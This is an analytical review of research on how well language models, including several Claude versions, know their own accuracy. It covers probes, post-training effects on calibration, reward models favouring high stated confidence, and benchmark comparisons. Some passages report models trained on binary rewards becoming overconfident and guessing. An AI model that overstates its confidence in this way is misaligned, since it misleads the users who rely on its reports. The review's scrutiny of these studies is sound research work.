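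Later studies of other companies' models suggest that much of the success in predicting whether a model will answer correctly comes from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a tiny text-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It could have relied on the subject of a question, or on whether the question offers only two possible answers, which makes it easier to guess.

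On the dataset with the highest score, a classifier that read Llama's internals reached 0.89, only 0.06 more than the question-only one. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that no subject appeared in both training and testing. Both classifiers got worse, but the question-only one fell further, to 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the other. This suggests that Llama's internals hold information beyond the question's subject. However, the difference may overstate self-knowledge, because the question-only classifier relies on a model with 22.7 million parameters, which probably misses some signs of difficulty that Llama can pick up from the text.

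A fairer comparison is with another model of similar ability. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen 2.5 72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that a model has little or no private information about its own correctness, and that predicting correctness depends on exposure to a record of past answers.

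These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Xiao and colleagues report that Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as either model. Because neither model clearly beats that baseline, comparing them can't show much about which knows more. The researchers did find similar patterns in other settings. For example, when the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the right ones.

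*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) returns to the approach of the 12B experiment and looks at questions on which models disagree. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a model would answer correctly from either its own activations or another model's. Over full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were all right or all wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so one model's success was a good proxy for another's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations did better for all three of the main models tested, but they had no advantage on maths.

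The advantage on factual questions is statistically reliable but tiny. When Ashuach and colleagues added a fourth, larger model, the gain on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Probes on a model's own activations scored about 0.48 to 0.58 on these questions, where chance is 0.5. At the best layers, the gain was up to 0.08.

This fits the small differences between the two 12B models. A model's internals seem to carry some private information about whether it knows a particular fact, but P(IK) succeeds mostly because of information that another model could also use. The lack of an advantage in maths also makes sense, since whether a model can solve a problem depends more on the problem's structure than on which facts the model memorised.

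### When confidence tracks consistency

A classifier could also use private information that has no direct connection to the truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the trained confidence tracked. The models made their predictions before answering, as with P(IK), but they could see the options for each multiple-choice question. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic.

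Multiple choice made it possible to compute two quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is a well-known fact or a firm misconception, while its accuracy is 0.97 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

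Before training, the confidence the models stated in text barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the confidence produced by a probe on their activations had a correlation of 0.73 on subjects left out of the training data. The two figures therefore differ in how confidence was measured as well as in training.

On medical questions from new specialties, Qwen 3.5 9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Training did not reward confidence in consistent errors, since the target for such questions was close to zero, but the model still learned a rule that fails on them.

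On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test, multiplication by one-digit numbers, was not very different from the training data, which included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the models' confidence again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the more a question differed in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

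The order in which the models learned also supports this. On the academic and medical questions, their confidence first came to track consistency, on both training questions and new ones. It came to track accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, since the model uses a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which the model has learned from its results how well it does on certain kinds of question.

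The probe was at the end of the network, where the model's answer probabilities are easy to read, so its confidence scores may simply have reflected them. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The closer tracking of accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency, which makes simple copying from the output an unlikely explanation.

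Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a related pattern in probes applied to answers a model has already given. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, Lu separated the signal for whether an answer was correct from the signal for whether the model endorsed it. Only the endorsement signal carried over reliably between maths and factual questions. On cases chosen because correctness and endorsement conflicted, ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

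These results make P(IK) training less promising as a way to catch errors that a model makes consistently. The training can teach a model to doubt a particular misconception if the data includes a question about it or similar ones. On an unfamiliar subject, the model is more likely to base its confidence on how consistently it gives the same answer, and it repeats misconceptions consistently. Trained confidence and agreement among repeated samples may therefore both reflect this consistency, rather than being independent checks on an answer.

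Confidence of this kind can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options for each of 100 questions, and that option is right for 85 of them. Its sampled answers are right about 83% of the time on average, so a confidence of 83% on every question is perfectly calibrated, though it doesn't help identify the 15 questions where the model favors a wrong option. If the favored option is right for only 60 of 100 questions on a new subject, and the model has no record of its accuracy on that subject to learn from, its confidence may stay at 83% while its accuracy drops to 59%.

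It is uncertain how far this applies to Claude, because Yax and colleagues tested small, compressed models on multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. A larger model may recognise more of its own misconceptions. Outside researchers can ask Claude to forecast its own success, but they generally lack the access needed to train a value head or probe on it.

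## What does post-training do to calibration?

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) briefly tested RLHF models that Anthropic had trained from the study's base models to be helpful and harmless. The RLHF models' calibration looked very poor, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

Dividing the logits by a number is what a temperature setting does. In a choice between two options, A and B, only the difference between their logits, $d$, affects the probabilities:

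$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, a probability of 98% corresponds to $d = \ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89$. Raising $T$ to 2.5 reduces this to 1.56, and the probability falls to about 83%. The same change turns 90% into 71% and 60% into 54%. The probabilities all move towards 50% but stay in the same order.

The temperature adjustment works at many levels of confidence, which suggests that the RLHF models still ranked their answers sensibly but gave probabilities that were too extreme by roughly the same factor throughout. Using the same temperature of 2.5 for all three evaluations makes it less likely that the value suited one test by chance. Kadavath and colleagues weren't surprised by the miscalibration, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also point to earlier Anthropic work on gender bias,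 in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't repair. The table shows how this could happen on three kinds of two-option question, where a calibrated base model gives its favoured option a probability of 60%, 75% and 90%. Light training multiplies every $d$ by 2.5, while heavy training raises the favoured option to 99.9% on every question.

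| Base model | After light training | Light training, logits divided by 2.5 | After heavy training | Heavy training, logits divided by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 75% | 94% | 75% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 90% | 99.9% | 94% |

A temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes the light training. After heavy training, a temperature of about 6.3 would bring the confidence in all three answers to 75%, which matches their average accuracy if the three kinds of question are equally common. The ECE would then be zero, but the confidence would not distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Temperature also can't move a probability across 50%, so if training has made the model prefer the wrong option, temperature can't reverse that preference.

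*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case closer to the right-hand side of the table. Its model had an ECE of 0.195 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Adjusting the temperature lowered this only to 0.113. Further training aimed at calibration lowered it to 0.024, so the information needed for good calibration was still recoverable, though not with a single temperature. Training on ECE alone, however, drove the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

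### Before and after in other companies' models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison, plotting the model's probability for each of the options A to D against accuracy on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made calibration significantly worse. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI withheld its training method, so the plots can't show which part of post-training was responsible. The report also doesn't test whether changing the temperature would have helped.

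*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three open models from the Mistral 7B family: the base model, one further trained to imitate example replies, and one given both that training and preference training (DPO). It measures calibration over the meanings of free-text answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Imitation training uses a proper scoring rule as its loss, as base-model training does, but DPO does not. In this family, then, the damage came mainly from preference training, and much less from turning a base model into one that answers questions.

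### Stated confidence in Claude 1 and Claude 2

All of these results concern probabilities, which users of Claude never see. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether post-trained models are better calibrated when they state their confidence. They first compared versions of Llama 2 70B from before and after post-training, and confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its probabilities. They then tested Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

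For Claude, the researchers estimated internal confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how much they agreed. For stated confidence, they asked the model for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE for agreement among samples and for two of these prompts.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
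|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, agreement among samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated with one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated with four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2, agreement among samples | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.409 |
| Claude 2, stated with one guess | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.345 |
| Claude 2, stated with four guesses | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.274 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE). For Claude, this depends on the prompt. When Claude 2 gave one guess, its stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than agreement among its sampled answers on TriviaQA, worse on SciQ and somewhat better on TruthfulQA. Its ECE fell by more than half only on SciQ with four guesses. Asking for several guesses may help for the same reason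 that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

The comparison is also biased against agreement among samples. Tian and colleagues sampled Claude with its default top-p of 0.7, which limits the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If the first word of an answer has a probability of 75%, it is the only word the model can choose. All ten samples then start the same way, and an underlying confidence of 75% can look like 100%. The GPT models used a top-p of 1, which doesn't have this effect. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was still better calibrated than its agreement on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.068 for one guess compared with 0.140, so the sampling setting can't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain a good part of it for Claude.

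Rescaling helped Claude 2's stated confidence much more than its agreement across ten samples. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the ECE from 0.345 to 0.115 for one stated guess, but only from 0.409 to 0.368 for agreement. When all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100% at any temperature, even though some of those answers may have had a probability of 80% and others 99%. Rescaling Claude 2's token probabilities directly might therefore still have worked, as it did for Anthropic's research models.

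On TriviaQA, Claude 1's stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct than agreement among ten sampled answers, while Claude 2's was slightly better. Tian and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy of the top-ranked ones over every possible cut-off. For Claude 1, this average was 0.915 using agreement and 0.839 using the confidence stated with a single guess. For Claude 2, it was 0.882 using agreement and 0.903 using stated confidence. Unlike AUROC, this measure also depends on accuracy, and taking the most common of ten answers can itself make the answers more accurate.

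Tian and colleagues had no base version of either model, so their results don't measure what post-training did to Claude. The results do show that a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Both models are also long out of date, and the results don't establish how well calibrated stated confidence is in later Claude models.

### Why rewards can produce overconfidence

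Part of the explanation follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model faces many two-way questions on which option A is right 60% of the time, and it can't tell the questions apart. Base-model training gives the lowest penalty when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

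$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This is highest when $q$ is 1, so the model gets the most reward by always picking A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time. The same argument applies when A is right 75% or 90% of the time, so enough of this training would give every answer a probability near 100%, as in the heavy-training column of the table. Lighter training would move the probabilities only part of the way, which fits the result that a modest temperature change repaired the calibration of Anthropic's research models.

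*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises a similar argument about abstention, which Kalai and colleagues made in 2025. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. If developers train and select models for high scores on such tests, they reward guessing. This is a good explanation of why models answer when they should abstain, but a weaker one of why they overstate their confidence, because a model could guess every time and say it was only 10% sure without losing any points.

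Bias in reward models, which predict people's preferences during RLHF, is a more direct explanation for high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a standard test of reward models. In one condition, they gave reward models the same reply twice, once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the reply.

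Because the two versions differed only in the added score, the preference can't have come from the quality of the reply. A well-designed reward would favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. If it favours high confidence on both, training rewards a model for claiming more confidence regardless of whether its replies are good. But the experiment used numerical scores, so it is only indirect evidence that reward models favour confident wording. It also tested the reward models rather than the models trained with them, and Leng and colleagues describe the bias as a potential explanation for overconfidence in the trained models. The experiment didn't include the reward models Anthropic uses for Claude.

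### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the model's, seems to add to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) tested six recent open-weight models on three benchmarks, using three ways of measuring confidence. The models gave up to 26% higher confidence to an answer marked as their own than to the identical answer marked as the user's, a difference the researchers call "ownership bias".

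This is better evidence of self-favouring than the earlier finding that base models have trouble detecting their own mistakes. The answer was the same in both conditions, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. The P(True) prompt in Anthropic's 2022 study couldn't have revealed this bias because it didn't identify who had written the answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training itself harms calibration and that the chat format adds to the harm. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining, and narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models. The 26% figure is a maximum, so the typical effect is smaller.

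The fix only requires changing the prompt, so outside researchers could also try it on Claude. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that post-training can make models more inclined to agree with users. Presenting an answer as the user's could therefore raise a model's confidence in it. Ownership bias was evidently the stronger effect in the six open-weight models, but that could differ in Claude, or when the user sounds certain.

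### Rewarding calibration directly

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, answer, and then state a confidence $q$. Their reward subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

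It isn't obvious that this reward is safe, because a model might learn to give answers that are certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right, while a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

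A logarithmic penalty, like the one in base-model training, could reward the model for deliberately answering wrong. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many questions so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. The table compares the base model with one trained only for correct answers and one trained with the Brier term. The "other tests" columns average results over six tests of trivia, maths, science and common sense that the models had not trained on. Confidence is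 the number each model stated.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, AUROC | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Trained for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also improved discrimination, which changing the temperature can't do.

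Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA, training for correct answers lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. If a model is overconfident at every level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 93% for the base model and 100% for the trained model. So the model became more confident, and its ECE improved only because its accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, and the same rise in confidence made the ECE worse.

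The base model was also badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning. Well-calibrated token probabilities in base models, as in the 2022 study, evidently don't guarantee well-calibrated stated confidence, at least at this model size. The reward for correct answers didn't depend on stated confidence, since the researchers asked this model for a confidence only when testing it. Its move to near-total certainty was a side effect that the reward alone doesn't explain.

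The reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did, though asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number also helped. Adding this analysis step to the model trained only for correct answers lowered its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the Brier term raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, the Brier term lowered the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the model without the Brier term, also reached 0.10 and had better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67). But the classifier requires running a second large model, and on tests outside maths its ECE was higher than that of the model trained with the Brier term (0.33 or 0.27, depending on how they trained the classifier, compared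 with 0.25).

As with P(IK), calibration transferred only partly to new tasks. The average ECE on unfamiliar tests was 0.21, which is still large. On these tests, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidence levels added up to more than 100%. The results come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they don't show how well the method would work on a model like Claude or whether Anthropic uses anything similar.

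### Do recent Claude models lean towards pessimism?

The most direct claim about post-training and recent Claude models comes from a test of forecasts. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still shaky. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100. The researchers call the difference "skew":

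$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

A positive skew is called optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, ranging from +4.2 to +16.6, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at +6.1. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). The signs for all three Claude models were the same in six languages. When the scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared.

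The formula doesn't support the labels, however, because swapping the two answers leaves the skew unchanged. A model that gives 70% for success and 20% for failure has the same skew, −10, as one that gives 20% for success and 70% for failure. Skew shows whether a model's two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%, but not which outcome the model leans towards.

Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answer to each question for six models, from a smaller set of runs. Subtracting the average for failure from the average for success gives a more natural measure of optimism.

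| Model | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 leans towards failure, but slightly less than Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the paper classes as optimistic. This lean isn't evidence of bias, because the scenarios are invented and have no true outcomes, and failure may be more likely in them. For the same reason, when the paper calls Sonnet's failure estimates "near-accurate", it means only that they are near 50%.

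Skew measures something relevant to calibration. Exactly one outcome in each pair can happen, so a model's probabilities for the two should average 50%, whatever the true chance of success. Half the skew is the amount by which the average misses 50%. On average, Sonnet 4.6 gave the outcome named in the question a probability about 4 points too low, Opus 4.6 about 3 points too low, and Haiku 4.5 about 3 points too high. These errors are small, but the two larger models seem to have had a slight bias against whichever outcome they were asked about. A reader who wants one estimate from Claude could ask both questions and rescale the answers to add up to 100%.

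Cho and Koshiyama attribute the sign of the skew to post-training. Their main evidence is a comparison of 11 base models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. This is good evidence that post-training can shift the skew, and that the direction differs between developers. But the claim that post-training "sets the sign" is too strong, since the sign did not change in 5 of the 11 pairs. The base models' skews also ranged from −33.7 to +16.1, so a negative skew can come from earlier training.

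None of the 11 pairs includes a Claude model. Cho and Koshiyama instead take the differences between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as a sign that Anthropic trains its tiers differently. They argue that size can't explain the differences, because Sonnet has a more negative skew than the larger Opus. But Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation than the other two, and the models may differ in base training as well as post-training. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that comparisons between a developer's tiers aren't causal evidence on their own. The negative skew in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could have come from their base models or from post-training, and outside researchers can't check which because Anthropic hasn't released the base models.

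## How closely does Claude's stated confidence match its accuracy on test questions?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't see Claude's token probabilities, but they can ask it questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each reply, and compare that confidence with its accuracy. In most of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, a Claude model is the best calibrated or close to it. However, the same studies report expected calibration errors (ECEs) for Claude from 0.03 to 0.45, with the largest on tests where Claude gets many questions wrong but remains too confident.

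### The comparisons

Mei and colleagues, at Princeton University, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Averaged over the four prompts described earlier, Claude had the lowest ECE on ARC-Challenge (school science), five MMLU subjects and SimpleQA (short factual questions). DeepSeek R1 had the lowest on StrategyQA (questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Claude was still overconfident, especially when it stated a confidence between about 60% and 80%.

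SimpleQA is the most informative of the five because every model answered fewer than 40% of its questions correctly, so high accuracy couldn't hide overconfidence. It includes only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once, which may make it harder for another OpenAI model than for Claude. But that wouldn't explain Claude's lead over DeepSeek and Gemini.

Sonnet 5 is the newest Claude model in any of these studies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. On MMLU-Pro, each model gave an option letter, a justification of at most 30 words, and a probability from 1 to 100 that its answer was correct. Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on that test. On MMMU-Pro, its mean confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy and its ECE was 0.108, so nearly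 all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. The other seven models were also overconfident on MMMU-Pro, one of them by 59.6 points.

Two studies tested the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with very different results. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, ran 24,000 trials with four models on four benchmarks, asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). With the benchmarks pooled, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.122, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.185), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.272) and Kimi K2 (0.726). But its ECE was 0.03 on the science questions in ARC and 0.43 on TriviaQA, where its mean confidence was 88% and its accuracy 46%. The pooled figure understates its overconfidence on TriviaQA, partly because it was underconfident by 9 points on HellaSwag, a test of common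 sense.

There are good reasons to distrust this study's numbers. Ghosh and Panday report that Haiku's confidence had a standard deviation of 41.0 around a mean of 86.0, and they take the wide spread as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, that spread is impossible. The standard deviation is largest when every value is either 0 or 100, and with a mean of 86 it can't exceed

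$$\sqrt{86 \times 14} \approx 34.7$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported figure (16.1 around a mean of 99.5) is also above the maximum possible, about 7.1. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four endings would score 25%, so the software probably misread many of its answers. If similar faults affected the other models' results, the ranking could be wrong.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), a Khan Academy study, gave Haiku 4.5 a task closer to everyday use. Haiku read a conversation between a high-school student and an AI about a maths problem, decided whether the student had shown understanding of a particular point, gave a reason of up to 25 words, and then stated the probability that its decision was correct. Three experts had judged each of the 2,100 cases, and their majority view counted as the right answer. Haiku was right 91.7%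 of the time and underconfident by 1.6 points, with an ECE of 0.042. Its stated probabilities also distinguished well between correct and incorrect decisions, with an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Two more papers tested the larger Opus models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked each model 200 questions, three times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) grouped answers to proof tasks by the model's confidence level. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average calibration error of 0.13, and 0.05 at the highest confidence level. Its average was close to that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 (both 0.12), even though only 41% of its answers were right.

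The table gathers the main results. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and a dash marks a figure that doesn't appear in the results above.

| Claude model | Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | Five benchmarks | Average of four prompts | – | Positive | Lowest of four models overall | Mei and colleagues |
| Sonnet 3.7 | LifeEval (808) | Probability from 0 to 1, after brief reasoning | 54.5% | −1.4 | 0.040 | Michael and colleagues |
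| Sonnet 4 | LifeEval (808) | Same | 54.0% | −4.2 | 0.063 | Michael and colleagues |
| Haiku 3 | LifeEval (808) | Same | 53.0% | +26.7 | 0.267 | Michael and colleagues |
| Sonnet 4 | HaluEval (1,790) | Probability that a supplied answer is correct | 52.1% | +43.6 | 0.45 | Michael and colleagues |
| Haiku 4.5 | Four benchmarks (6,000) | Rating from 0 to 100 | 75.4% | +10.6 | 0.122 | Ghosh and Panday |
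| Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA only (1,500) | Same | 45.9% | +42.3 | 0.43 | Ghosh and Panday |
| Haiku 4.5 | Scoring students' understanding (2,100) | Probability from 0 to 100, after a short reason | 91.7% | −1.6 | 0.042 | Burleigh |
| Opus 4.5 | Proof tasks | Confidence in levels | 41% | – | 0.13 | *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* |
| Sonnet 4.6 | ConfidenceBench (200) | Three runs | 69.0% | – | 0.096 | *ConfidenceBench* |
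| Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench (200) | Three runs | 76.0% | – | 0.069 | *ConfidenceBench* |
| Sonnet 5 | MMMU-Pro (998) | Probability with the answer | – | +10.1 | 0.108 | Choi and colleagues |

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

LifeEval, the life-expectancy test in Michael and colleagues' preregistered study of 11 models, compares the models' confidence with known probabilities. In one question, the model must predict how old an American man who has reached age 25 will be when he dies, and state how certain it is that its answer is within 5 years of the truth.

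Suppose the model answers 78 with 35% confidence. The answer counts as right if the man dies between the ages of 73 and 83, and US life tables give the chance of that:

$$p = \sum_{i=73}^{83} S_i \, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that a 25-year-old man lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that a man who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. If the sum were 30%, the model would be overconfident by 5 points on this one question.

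The researchers varied the person's sex and age, and set the permitted error at 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The best possible guesses would fall within the permitted error 56.8% of the time on average, and nearly every model came near that limit. The three Claude models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in their calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence was 53.1%, almost the same as its score. Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident, and Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, gave a mean confidence of 79.8%.

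Gemini 2.5 Pro (ECE 0.025), o3 (0.029) and DeepSeek R1 (0.031) were better calibrated on this test than Sonnet 3.7. They may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and a model can memorise them. When the researchers used Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning, it flagged clear use of specific table values in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from Claude. On the questions where Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of knowing the tables, its ECE was 0.037. The other three models had too few such answers (35 to 45 each) for a useful comparison.

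### The hard-easy effect

Averaged over all 11 models, confidence was too high on the hardest LifeEval questions and too low on the easiest. When guesses could be off by at most 1 year, the models gave 34.2% confidence to guesses that had a 9.6% chance of being close enough. When they could be off by up to 20 years, the models gave 80.5% confidence to guesses with a 92.0% chance. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have found it in people since the 1970s.

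The models' confidence changed with difficulty, but too little. Between the two extremes, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of probability. If the relation is a straight line, confidence and probability are equal at about 66%. The average model is then overconfident when the true probability is below 66% and underconfident when it is above.

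Michael and colleagues measured the effect as how much a model's overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A model whose confidence never changed would score about 1, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point of overconfidence. Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.180 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.327. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest, at 0.053, though its knowledge of the tables probably helped.

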